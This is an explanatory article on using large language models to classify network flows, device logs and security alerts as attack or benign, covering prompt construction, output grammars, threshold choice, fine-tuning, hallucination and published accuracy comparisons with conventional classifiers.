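# Using large language models to classify network traffic as attack or benign: hallucination and multi-step verification

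## What is being classified, and where does a language model come in?

Network intrusion detection means monitoring a computer network for signs of attack. Software does most of the monitoring, and people decide which of its warnings matter. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do parts of both tasks. They read traffic summaries, device logs and security alerts and classify them as attack or benign. They also explain their answers fluently, but some explanations contain claims that the data does not support. The data contains little information, which helps explain how this happens.

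### Packets, flow records and logs

Computers on a network exchange data in small blocks called packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and delivery instructions, and usually a payload, which holds the content. A busy network carries too many packets to store them all, so routers and monitoring tools summarise them. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain time and share common properties. Traditionally those properties are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports (numbers that direct traffic to a particular program on a machine) and the transport protocol. A flow record summarises one flow in a single line. The common format is NetFlow, from the equipment maker Cisco, which *Cisco Systems NetFlow Services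 Export Version 9* (Claise) describes.

The open-source network monitor Zeek writes a similar record for each connection. Here are the main fields of an example from its documentation:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ts | 1591367999.430166 | Start time: 5 June 2020, 14:39:59 UTC |
| id.orig_h, id.orig_p | 192.168.4.76, 46378 | The machine that opened the connection (an internal address) and its temporary port |
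| id.resp_h, id.resp_p | 31.3.245.133, 80 | The machine that answered, on the usual port for web traffic |
| proto, service | tcp, http | Transport protocol, and the application protocol that Zeek recognised |
| duration | 0.254 | Length in seconds |
| orig_bytes, resp_bytes | 77, 295 | Payload bytes sent in each direction |
| orig_pkts, resp_pkts | 6, 4 | Packets sent in each direction |
| conn_state | SF | The connection opened and closed normally |

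So an internal machine sent a very small web request and got a small reply in about a quarter of a second. But Zeek takes TCP byte counts from sequence numbers, so the counts can be inaccurate for large connections, and its duration field leaves out some trailing packets.

The record doesn't include the content of the 77 bytes or the intent behind them. A program checking for updates, a person opening a page and malware requesting instructions could all produce the same record. It also has no field for authorisation, so a scan by a tester the company hired looks like a scan by an intruder. Capturing whole packets would recover only some of the missing information, because much traffic is encrypted. *From Flows to Words* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites encryption and privacy rules as the reasons detection relies on packet counts, byte ratios and timing.

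Device logs record what happened on a machine. Gerhards (2009), in *The Syslog Protocol*, set the standard format, and the software company One Identity explains it with this sample line (host name shortened):

`<34>1 2003-10-11T22:14:15.003Z mymachine su - ID47 - 'su root' failed for lonvick on /dev/pts/8`

The 34 is a priority code that combines facility 4 (security and authorisation messages) with severity 2 (critical). The 1 is the format version. Next come the time, the machine and the program, which here is `su`, a Unix command for switching to another account. The first dash marks an unknown process number, ID47 identifies the type of message, and the second dash marks an empty field for structured data. The free text at the end records that the user lonvick tried and failed to switch to root, the administrator account, from a particular terminal. A flow record would contain none of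 this, but even this line doesn't show whether lonvick mistyped a password or somebody else was using the account.

### Why there are more alerts than attacks

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that watches traffic and raises alerts when something may be wrong. *Large Language Models for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) traces the field from fixed rules in the late 1980s, through statistical baselines in the mid-1990s, to machine learning in the early 2000s. All three approaches remain in use.

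A signature detector compares each event with a list of known bad patterns. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2007, gives the example of an email attachment called "freepics.exe". Matching on that name is fast and reliable, but it misses the file if an attacker renames it "freepics2.exe".

Anomaly detectors build a profile of normal behaviour, such as the share of bandwidth that web traffic usually uses during working hours, and flag large departures from it. They can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but they also flag a maintenance team's large monthly file transfer if it did not occur while the detector was building its profile.

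A trained classifier learns from flows that people have already labelled. The standard training file of UNSW-NB15, a public dataset that Rehman and colleagues use, holds 175,341 labelled rows with 42 features each. Methods that combine many decision trees do well on such tables. But when the network or the attacks change, the team has to relabel data and retrain the classifier.

Alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates them. The team uses a security information and event management system (SIEM), a searchable store of logs and alerts. In triage, the first decision on each alert, the team either dismisses the alert, which closes it without further review, or escalates it to an analyst for investigation.

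Most alerts flag harmless traffic, largely because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 flows in a million belong to attacks, and that a detector catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will raise 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes this base-rate problem as the central difficulty of intrusion detection. Tuning a detector to miss fewer attacks usually makes it raise more false alarms.

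In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its network monitor raised about 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a SOC with nine members. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. This is one research centre with an unusually open network, so the proportions will differ elsewhere. However, SOC staff in *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most of their apparent false positives to benign triggers.

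A more precise pattern would not necessarily remove benign triggers, because the pattern has already matched what it was meant to match. To recognise them, the analyst needs to know the organisation, such as which server runs old software on purpose or who has permission to scan. A large number of alerts also doesn't guarantee that every attack is covered. In Illinois, the network alerts gave no sign of 4 of the 11 successful attacks.

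### Three jobs for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. A user gives it a prompt, which can contain instructions, examples and data, and it writes a reply. With suitable software, it can also search a database and use the results before it answers.

The most direct use of a language model is to label raw flows. Rehman and colleagues turned each flow into a short text and had the model return "attack" or "benign" with a probability. No other detector had processed the flow first, so the model served as the NIDS.

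A language model can also explain a label that another detector has already assigned. In *eX-NIDS*, Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 flows that a conventional NIDS had flagged and asked why they were malicious. Language models are used this way partly because they are slow. Houssel and colleagues report that they are nearly 7,000 times slower than lightweight classifiers, which rules them out for live traffic but not for a small set of flagged flows. However, because the prompt presents the flow as malicious, a false alarm from the detector can lead the model to explain an attack that never happened.

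The third job is alert triage with search tools. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network through a live SIEM. The model received one alert at a time. It could look up related alerts, search for an address or user name, count events and look for unusual patterns. It then had to dismiss or escalate the alert and justify the decision. Unlike in the other two jobs, the model had to choose what evidence to collect.

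Security teams have several reasons to want this help, including more readable output. Older explanation methods assign a numerical weight to each feature, and an analyst needs some training in machine learning to interpret the weights. Houssel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read explanations from a language model scored 39.5% higher on a quiz about a detector's decisions than people who read rule-based ones. But the quiz measured understanding and did not rigorously test whether the explanations were correct.

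Teams also hope to avoid retraining. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models powered Network Attack Detection*, point out that a few labelled examples in the prompt can adapt a model to a new attack without changing its parameters. They expect lower precision than training would give, because a few examples may not represent the traffic well.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues also expect language models to connect traffic data with context from logs, emails and threat reports, which conventional classifiers mostly ignore. This is probably the best argument for using language models on benign triggers, but it applies mainly to triage. A model that labels a single flow record has only that record and its general knowledge, which don't include context such as the company's maintenance schedule.

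### Measuring the errors

Researchers score these systems by comparing each decision with the true label. The simplest method that Tsegai and colleagues tested, which they call Direct-Prompt, let GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, make up to three searches and then decide. The sample held 225 attack alerts and 1,022 benign ones. The published scores imply these counts:

| | Escalated | Dismissed |
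|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts (225) | 134 true positives | 91 false negatives |
| Benign alerts (1,022) | 1 false positive | 1,021 true negatives |

"Positive" means that the system called the item an attack, and "true" means that it was right. The usual measures follow from the four cells:

- **Precision** is the share of items called attacks that are attacks: 134 / (134 + 1) = 0.993.
- **Recall** is the share of real attacks that the system catches: 134 / 225 = 0.596.
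- **False-negative rate** is the share of real attacks that it misses: 91 / 225 = 0.404.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.744. It falls sharply when either one is low.
- **Macro-F1** is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. The benign class scores 0.957 here, so macro-F1 is about 0.85.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 92.6%, which sounds good even though the system dismissed two in every five attack alerts. A system that dismissed every alert would reach 82%.

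Precision also depends on how common attacks are in the test, and they make up 18% of this sample. If only one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, roughly the share in Illinois, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 6%. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single false positive, but it shows why precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in a working SOC.

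### Hallucination and two other errors

These measures don't cover the reasons a model gives. A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its input and sources. For example, an explanation might cite a port number that is not in the record.

Researchers define hallucination differently. Houssel and colleagues use the word only for feature values that are missing from the prompt or differ from it, and they separately count cases where a model calls an ordinary temporary port suspicious. Under the wider definition, that claim is also a hallucination because it misstates how ports work. Zhang and colleagues use the term more broadly still, including when a model mistakes a harmless fluctuation in traffic for an attack. That mistake is often a different kind of error and needs a different remedy.

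A model can read its data correctly and still reach the wrong label. Given the Zeek record above, a model might accurately report the 77 bytes, the quarter of a second and port 80, note that malware sometimes makes short requests like this, and conclude that the flow is an attack when it was an update check. Someone who checked the explanation against the record would find no error. Sometimes the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. For 3 of the 225 attack alerts, Tsegai and colleagues found a log line with the opposite label that was identical except for its timestamp and process number.

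A decision can also rest on missing data. Across the five methods that Tsegai and colleagues compared, 602 investigations dismissed a real attack alert, and in 211 of those the searches had returned no records. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. If a model closes the alert and correctly reports that the search returned no records, its decision is still poorly founded. If it instead writes that the host showed no other suspicious activity, it has also hallucinated.

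## How is a flow or a device log turned into a question for the model?

To classify a flow record with a language model, a program writes the record out as text, adds a question, and converts the model's reply into a decision that other software can use. Rehman and colleagues built a complete pipeline of this kind for UNSW-NB15 flows. They used small open models from 2023 and 2024, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, and did not train any of them.

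### Choosing the fields

A short prompt has room for only some of the features in UNSW-NB15. Rehman and colleagues kept features that had helped their conventional classifiers or that analysts would recognise. These include the protocol, service, connection state and duration, and measures of the packets and bytes in each direction. They also kept the time to live (TTL), a counter that each router on the path reduces by one, and three timings from the handshake that opens a TCP connection.

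Including addresses and ports can make a test too easy. In a laboratory dataset a few machines often launch all the attacks, so a model can learn their addresses instead of their behaviour. Mehavilla, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models effectiveness for flow-based intrusion detection*, therefore removed addresses, ports, start times and connection identifiers from Zeek records before training. Labelled examples in a prompt can create the same shortcut. Mehavilla and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 scored above 95% with ten examples, but the features it relied on included IP addresses.

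Software can also choose the fields. Tejero-Fernández and Sánchez-Macián (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models For Threat Detection in IoT Security Logs*, ranked more than 60 features of traffic from smart devices and kept the top seven. Four of the seven describe MQTT, a messaging protocol for such devices, and none gives a packet count, a byte count or a duration. Even after training, their best model recognised only about a fifth of the floods that used ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command. The missing fields probably explain much of this low rate, because none of the seven describes ICMP traffic.

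### Rounding the numbers and adding flags

Language models split text into pieces called tokens, and they often split numbers awkwardly. Cui, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *TrafficLLM* that one model breaks the port number 43731 into five digits and "checksum" into three fragments. Training a tokenizer on network traffic cut the average packet from 1,445 tokens to 699. Rounding is an easier way to shorten the text, and a duration of 0.41 seconds is usually as informative as 0.412318.

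Rehman and colleagues also do some arithmetic in advance, so that the model doesn't have to:

- packet rate = (spkts + dpkts) / max(10⁻⁶, dur)
- byte ratio = (sbytes + 1) / (dbytes + 1)

"s" stands for the source, which opened the connection, "d" stands for the destination, and dur is the duration in seconds. The small constants prevent division by zero, but they can produce strange values. For example, two packets with the same timestamp get a rate of two million packets per second, and a single unanswered 200-byte message gets a byte ratio of 201.

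Six yes/no flags then mark patterns that analysts often find suspicious. The asymmetry flag, for example, is "yes" if the byte ratio or the equivalent packet ratio is above a cut-off. As written, this rule catches large uploads but not large downloads.

Consider this invented row:

`proto=tcp service=http state=FIN dur=0.412318 spkts=12 dpkts=4 sbytes=9840 dbytes=268 sttl=62 dttl=252 tcprtt=0.055104 synack=0.031012 ackdat=0.024092 ct_state_ttl=1`

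The packet rate is 16 / 0.412318 = 38.8 per second, the byte ratio is 9,841 / 269 = 36.6, and the packet ratio is 13 / 5 = 2.6. Rehman and colleagues give no values for their cut-offs, so those in this table are only illustrative:

| Flag | What it marks | Example cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Far more sent than received | Byte or packet ratio above 20 | Yes |
| Burst rate | Very fast traffic | Over 1,000 packets per second | No |
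| TTL anomaly | Possible forged or tunnelled traffic | Either TTL below 10 | No |
| TCP-timer anomaly | Implausible handshake timings | Any timing above 1 second | No |
| Rare service or state | Unusual type of connection | Under 1% of training rows | No |
| Short burst | Many packets in a brief flow | At least 10 packets in under 0.5 seconds | Yes |

The flags go at the top of the description, where they strongly influence the answer. Rehman and colleagues found that false alarms typically combined the asymmetry flag with a rare service or state in a short flow. Missed attacks often had moderate values and few flags. The hand-written rules therefore do part of the detection before the model receives the flow.

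Researchers disagree about how to lay out the text. Mehavilla and colleagues used bare values in a fixed order, such as `tcp - 0.398803 0 0 REJ`, and found that a JSON version with field names lowered scores by about 1%. Their models could learn what each position meant during training, but a model without that training needs the names to know that 0.398803 is a duration. Names may also help trained models. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) suggests them as the leading explanation for why its language model stayed comparatively stable when attackers altered their traffic to avoid detection.

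### Building the prompt

Zhang and colleagues divide a traffic prompt into a task description, a few labelled samples and a statement of the output format. A prompt for the row above could look like this, with a line of guidance added:

```
TASK
You are a network security analyst. Decide whether the last flow
is an attack or benign.

GUIDANCE
Strong asymmetry, very high packet rates and odd TTL or handshake
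values can indicate an attack. A single flag is weak evidence.

LABELLED SAMPLES
Flags: none. UDP, service dns, state CON, 0.03 s, 133 packets/s,
byte ratio 0.8, TTL 31/29. Label: benign
Flags: asymmetry, burst rate, TTL anomaly. UDP, no service, state INT,
0.00001 s, 200000 packets/s, byte ratio 201, TTL 254/0. Label: attack

FLOW TO CLASSIFY
Flags: asymmetry, short burst. TCP, service http, state FIN, 0.41 s,
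38.8 packets/s, byte ratio 36.6, packet ratio 2.6, TTL 62/252,
handshake 0.055 s (0.031 + 0.024), ct_state_ttl 1

FORMAT
Return one JSON object with "prediction" (attack or benign) and
"p_attack" (a number from 0 to 1).
```

Rehman and colleagues tested three types of prompt, which differ in how many of these parts they include:

| Prompt type | Contents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A short role and the flow | The model has to supply its own idea of what an attack looks like |
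| Instruction-guided | Also rules in plain language that match the flags | The model may apply a rule of thumb too rigidly |
| Few-shot | Also one or two labelled flows | The samples may not resemble the traffic under test |

With zero-shot prompts, several of the paper's models gave every flow the same label. Instructions alone did not reliably fix this in the smallest models. The best results came from prompts with flags, but it's unclear how much the labelled samples contributed, because the model and the number of test flows also changed between runs. The paper's text calls the best run few-shot, but its results table lists it as instruction-guided.

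Tejero-Fernández and Sánchez-Macián offer a cleaner comparison because they gave each model the same seven fields throughout. Adding labelled examples to the prompt raised the F1 score of Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from 2024, from 0.28 to 0.91 when it had to choose between attack and normal traffic. It raised the score of Llama 3.2 3B only from 0.40 to 0.45. When the models had to choose among fourteen attack types and normal traffic, none scored above 0.07, with or without examples. A prompt that works for one model or question may therefore fail on another.

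### Constraining the output and setting a threshold

The model might not follow the format statement. It might add an apology, invent a third label or write a paragraph that a program can't interpret. Tejero-Fernández and Sánchez-Macián limited some replies to three tokens, but this doesn't guarantee a valid label.

Rehman and colleagues enforce the format with a grammar, a set of rules that the software applies while the model is writing. A simplified version might be:

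```
root  ::= "{\"prediction\":\"" label "\",\"p_attack\":" score "}"
label ::= "attack" | "benign"
score ::= "0." [0-9] [0-9] | "1.00"
```

At each step, the software discards every token that would break the output rules, and the model picks from the rest. For the label, it can only write "attack" or "benign", even if "unclear" would otherwise be the most likely next word. The temperature, which controls randomness, is zero, so the model always picks the most likely permitted token.

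For the example flow, suppose the model returns:

`{"prediction":"benign","p_attack":0.40}`

The reply contains both a label and a score, and in the runs with a tuned threshold it is the score that decides. The software calls a flow an attack if p_attack reaches a threshold τ. To choose τ, Rehman and colleagues ran the model on a small development set of labelled flows, separate from the test flows, and took the value with the highest F1:

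τ* = argmax F1(p_attack ≥ τ), for τ between 0 and 1

Suppose the development set has three attacks, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign flows, with scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches two attacks and raises one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.67. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three attacks with the same false alarm, which raises F1 to 0.86. Lowering it to 0.2 adds a second false alarm, and F1 drops to 0.75. So the team would choose 0.35 and keep it fixed for the test.

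The example flow scored 0.40, so the system now records it as an attack, although the model wrote "benign". If the flow was really a photo upload, the system has replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

### Why valid JSON and a stated probability guarantee so little

A grammar checks the form of an answer but not whether it fits the traffic, so it would accept either "attack" or "benign" for the same flow. It would also accept `{"prediction":"attack","p_attack":0.03}`, in which the label and the score contradict each other. If a pipeline fault left the flow description blank, the model would still have to return one of the two labels.

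A team can give the model more options. In *MalRAG* (2025), which compares each suspicious flow with stored examples, the model can answer "novel" if no stored example is similar enough. But "novel" suggests a new kind of attack, not a lack of evidence. A label for insufficient evidence would let the model abstain, provided the system then passes the case to a person.

Another problem is that nothing in the prompt or the grammar ties p_attack, the stated probability, to a measured frequency. The model generates it as text, digit by digit. Rehman and colleagues refer to choosing the threshold τ as calibration, but a score is usually called calibrated only if it matches how often the event happens: among 100 flows with a score of 0.70, about 70 should be attacks. Choosing τ doesn't calibrate p_attack in this sense, because moving the threshold doesn't change the scores.

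In one of their runs, they chose a threshold of 0.15 on 300 flows and tested it on another 1,700. The system caught all 849 attacks, but it also labeled 750 of the 851 benign flows as attacks, each time in valid JSON. Its F1 was 0.69, slightly above the 0.67 it would have scored by labeling every flow an attack. That baseline is high because half of the test flows were attacks and F1 gives no credit for correctly identifying benign traffic.

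The threshold also depends on the development set. If the team changes the model, the wording of the prompt or the mix of traffic, it has to choose a new threshold. To check whether the scores are calibrated, the team would need to group a larger set of labelled flows by score and compare each group's average score with its actual share of attacks.

### What training changes

Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them using labelled data. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes the training data as pairs, such as a flow and the label "port scan". Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for one flow is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes have the largest effect.

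Updating every parameter takes a lot of computing power, so many studies use LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* trained 0.82% of its model's parameters this way. *Lightweight LLMs for Network Attack Detection in IoT Networks* (2026) used QLoRA, a version that needs less memory, on a model with a billion parameters.

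Fine-tuning doesn't always improve the decision much. *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B improved slightly but still did little better than chance, and suggests that training mostly changed the style of its answers. By contrast, all three models that Tejero-Fernández and Sánchez-Macián fine-tuned scored perfectly at distinguishing attack from normal. But conventional classifiers also scored perfectly on the same seven fields, so that test was probably too easy to settle the disagreement.

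A fine-tuned model can still produce text, but its training examples determine what kind. Cui and colleagues trained theirs on examples that each contained an instruction, a list of fields such as `ip.len: 1360, ip.proto: 6`, and an answer like "Zeus", a family of malware. A model trained on such short answers will tend to reply with a single word.

A classification head goes further by replacing the model's output layer. Normally that layer assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), the researchers kept only two tokens during training, "1" for benign and "2" for malicious. If h is the list of numbers that the model computes from the prompt, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights for the two tokens, then:

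p(malicious) = exp(w₂·h) / (exp(w₁·h) + exp(w₂·h))

This produces a score directly and rules out invalid labels, but the score can still be badly calibrated, and the head cannot write an explanation. In that experiment, the researchers later put the trained weights back into the full output layer so that the model could write ordinary text again. But the training had rewarded only the correct label, so it did not teach the model to explain its decisions.

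Rehman and colleagues' JSON format also leaves out explanations, but a team could add a field for them to the grammar. A team using a classification head would need a second model to write the explanations, and that model would be explaining a label it did not produce, as in the eX-NIDS experiments.

### Preparing device logs

Device logs are already text, so the main difficulty is their volume. Published tests that use raw lines from firewalls or routers are hard to find. The "logs" that Tejero-Fernández and Sánchez-Macián used are rows of selected features. Those in *Memory-Augmented Log Analysis with Phi-4-mini* (2025) also appear to be flow records, since its training, validation and test sets together are exactly the size of the flow dataset UNSW-NB15. *Sample-Efficient LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Web Server Logs with Forensically Explainable Reasoning* (Kneip, Le-Khac and Nguyen-Le,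 2026) comes closer to testing raw device logs, with a few-shot prompt for web server logs that also asks for staged reasoning.

Administrators are already trying this with firewalls. A guide in ADMIN Magazine recommends uploading firewall logs to ChatGPT or pasting them into the chat, and splitting them into smaller pieces if there is too much data. Splitting by size alone can separate lines that only make sense together. Suppose a firewall records 148 failed logins and then a successful one. A program could condense the 149 lines to two:

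```
fw-2 sshd  Failed password for admin from 203.0.113.9
           first 03:24:10  last 03:29:57  count 148
fw-2 sshd  Accepted password for admin from 203.0.113.9
           at 03:30:02  count 1
```

The program removed the repeated text but kept the host and the times, which show that the successful login came five seconds after the last failure on the same machine. Without them, the two lines could describe unrelated events. A time window that ended at 03:30 would also hide the connection, because one prompt would contain only failures and the next only a login that looks normal. Overlapping windows reduce this risk.

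*From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) condenses logs from individual computers in much the same way. It merges events that match in everything except the timestamp, and records the first time, the last time and the count. This makes the logs much shorter but loses the intervals between events. Malware that contacts its operator exactly once a minute would look the same as a program that made the same number of connections at random times over the same period.

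Simply deleting duplicates would also lose their count. In a public set of 65,532 firewall records, *Optimal feature selection for firewall log analysis* (2026) found that 12.8% were exact copies of another row. The records don't include the time of day, so some copies may be separate connections. Repetition can also be a sign of an attack. The dataset's labels are the firewall's own actions, such as "allow" and "deny". A blocked connection isn't necessarily an attack, so a model that predicts these labels has learned the firewall's policy.

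Condensing the logs is often not enough. Sun and colleagues estimated that one set of logs from an exercise by DARPA, the US military's research agency, contained 32.76 million tokens. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, accepts 128,000 tokens, and even a limit of one million would hold only 3% of the logs. Longer prompts can also make a model less accurate. Sun and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o's accuracy at finding a relevant fact fell from 98.1% to 69.7% as the text grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens.

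The SHIELD system filters the logs first. A smaller model scores how unusual each event is, and the software keeps up to three 30-minute windows with the highest scores. The language model picks out suspicious commands from those windows, and the software adds up to 500 related events for the final investigation. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* divides alert logs by phases of the attacker's behaviour instead of by fixed periods. This could keep related steps together, but it depends on recognising the phases correctly.

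Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, use a library of searches to extract signs of known attacks from network alerts, connection records and Windows logs. Software then summarises the matches, selects the ones most relevant to each question and labels each with its source file. When they gave the model raw logs instead, it missed all of the attackers' servers because of context limits. When they gave it only network alerts, it could not identify the users involved, because that information was in the login records.

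Any filter can also remove the only relevant evidence, and no change to the prompt can then recover it. Cadet and colleagues developed their searches using known attacks and note that new types of attack would need new searches.

*Memory-Augmented Log Analysis with Phi-4-mini* adds the model's own earlier summaries of neighbouring records to each prompt. These summaries provide context in little space, but if one contains a false statement, the model can treat it as evidence in its next decision. Counts and times from ordinary software don't carry this risk.

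The wording of the question matters for both logs and flows. In *Leveraging Generative AI Models for Multidomain Network Security*, Brūzgienė, Grigaliūnas and colleagues gave six models several thousand NetFlow records at a time and asked 15 questions about them. With that many records, a model can detect a port scan that would look like a single failed connection in one flow. But one question was when "the anomalous or malicious activity" began and ended, which assumes that there was some. This was true in their tests, where every dataset contained an attack. In a SOC, the assumption would carry the same risk as the eX-NIDS prompts, which present every flow as malicious. Cadet and colleagues end their prompt by asking the model to answer from the evidence provided or to state that the evidence is insufficient.

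## How accurately do language models separate attacks from benign traffic?

Published accuracy ranges from chance level to 98%, depending on the model's input, whether it was trained on traffic and how the researchers built the test. Models that were not trained on traffic and read single flow records have done worst. Small models trained on labelled flows roughly match conventional classifiers when the test traffic comes from the same dataset as the training data. Among models not trained on traffic, those that investigate an alert with access to the packets score highest, but the two tests contain only 35 and 100 alerts.

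### 2024: close to guessing

In *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models*, from August 2024, the researchers asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B to mark flows as malicious or benign without any examples. They used two NetFlow datasets and held out 5% of each for testing. They also fine-tuned Llama 3, and the last row shows the better of their two training methods:

| Model | Training flows | NF-UNSW-NB15-v2: macro precision / recall | NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2: macro precision / recall |
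|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 50.85% / 53.47% | 50.25% / 51.02% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 48.56% / 40.56% | 49.66% / 49.73% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 50,000 | 55.18% / 51.67% | 55.02% / 58.79% |

Macro recall is the average of the share of attacks that the model caught and the share of benign flows that it recognised. Random guessing scores 50%, and so does giving every flow the same label. GPT-4 was therefore barely better than guessing. The explanations were also unreliable, at least for Llama 3, which made factual errors about addresses and protocols.

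For comparison, the researchers cite a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, with a weighted F1 of about 92% on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size, and about 96% of the flows in that dataset are benign. A program that labeled every flow benign would score about 94%, so the 92% is weak evidence that the forest detected attacks well. Later studies provide stronger evidence for conventional classifiers because they report more than one measure.

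### 2025: training helps more than prompting

Cui and colleagues published TrafficLLM in April 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and ChatGLM2 6B, two models from 2023, on up to 5,000 flows per class, and kept a tenth of the data for testing. Five of their ten datasets contain attacks:

| Dataset | Traffic to separate | TrafficLLM F1 | Best of 12 earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| USTC TFC 2016 | Ten kinds of malware, ten ordinary applications | 0.995 | 0.993 |
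| CSIC 2010 | Web attacks, normal requests | 0.985 | 0.900 |
| DAPT 2020 | Multi-stage intrusions, normal traffic | 0.981 | 0.944 |
| ISCX Botnet 2014 | Four botnets, normal traffic | 0.980 | 0.950 |
| CIC DoHBrw 2020 | Malicious and benign encrypted DNS lookups | 0.964 | 0.898 |

The gain is large for web attacks and tiny for malware. In a harder test, the researchers trained the model on the first stage of an intrusion, when the attacker looks for weaknesses, and tested it on the later stages. Its average F1 was 89.3%.

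TrafficLLM also classified replayed traffic that had been recorded at a security company, with F1 scores of 98.7% on the malware test (17,556 flows) and 99.8% on the web attack test (7,083 flows). The company's specialists had labelled this traffic by matching firewall rules or by examining logs that showed abnormal behaviour. An attack that matched no rule and looked normal in the logs would be mislabelled, so these tests can't show whether TrafficLLM finds attacks that the company misses.

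Rehman and colleagues (October 2025) did no training, and their scores are much lower. The language models received balanced samples of UNSW-NB15 flows, while the conventional classifiers trained on the official training file and faced the full official test file:

| Model | Test flows | Accuracy | F1 for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B with flags | 200 | 0.785 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3B with flags, examples and a tuned threshold | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
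| Qwen 2.5 7B with flags | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Random forest | 82,332 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Linear support vector machine | 82,332 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct one another's errors) | 82,332 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The macro-F1 on the 200 flows was 0.78. Rehman and colleagues attribute the lower scores on larger samples to the limits of prompting. But testing a fixed system on more flows makes the estimate more precise and shouldn't systematically lower it. With 200 flows, the margin of error around 78.5% is about plus or minus six percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall to 50%. Something else probably changed between the runs, such as the prompt, the settings or how the researchers drew the sample. The result on 2,000 flows is a reason not to rely on the result from 200.

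Mehavilla and colleagues, also in October 2025, ran a more even comparison. They trained three small language models and six conventional ones on the same Zeek records from CIC IoT 2023, a dataset of smart-home traffic. The records fell into four classes: benign, scanning, denial-of-service floods and Mirai, a botnet that takes over smart devices. Each class had 10,000 training flows in the first round and 50,000 in the second, with another 10,000 for testing.

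With the smaller training set, XGBoost scored an F1 of 0.967 at separating attacks from benign traffic, and the best language model, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, scored 0.965. XGBoost missed 3.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the benign flows. GPT-Neo missed 3.8% and flagged 2.6%. Both mostly confused scanning with benign traffic. Llama 3.2 1B, the largest of the three language models, did worst, with an F1 of 0.946.

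It's unclear how much pretraining on language helps these models. GPT-2 had an F1 of 0.962 with pretraining and 0.958 when Mehavilla and colleagues trained it from random starting values. In the TrafficLLM experiments, removing pretraining sharply reduced performance on traffic that had changed since the model was trained, such as new versions of apps and later stages of an attack. Pretraining may matter mainly for unfamiliar traffic, but the two studies also used very different models, which could explain the difference.

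### 2026: packet captures, a second network and newer models

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested alert triage in a benchmark called SIABench, published in March. They ran two signature detectors, Snort and Suricata, over public packet captures and collected the alerts. Each model received one alert and a capture file of about 10,000 packets. It could run tools such as Tshark, which searches and decodes packets, read the output and decide what to run next. It then had to say whether the alert was a true or a false positive. The figures are correct answers:

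| Model | TII-SSRC-23: 50 attack alerts | TII-SSRC-23: 50 false alerts | CIC-IDS2017: 5 attack alerts | CIC-IDS2017: 30 false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 50 | 4 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 | 42 | 4 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 32 | 4 | 14 |

GPT-5 was right on 98% of the first set and 97% of the second, compared with 75% and 51% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Most of the gap comes from false alerts. GPT-4o-mini classified 34 of the 80 false alerts as real, while GPT-5 made no such errors. A team that used the cheaper model would therefore filter out far fewer false alerts.

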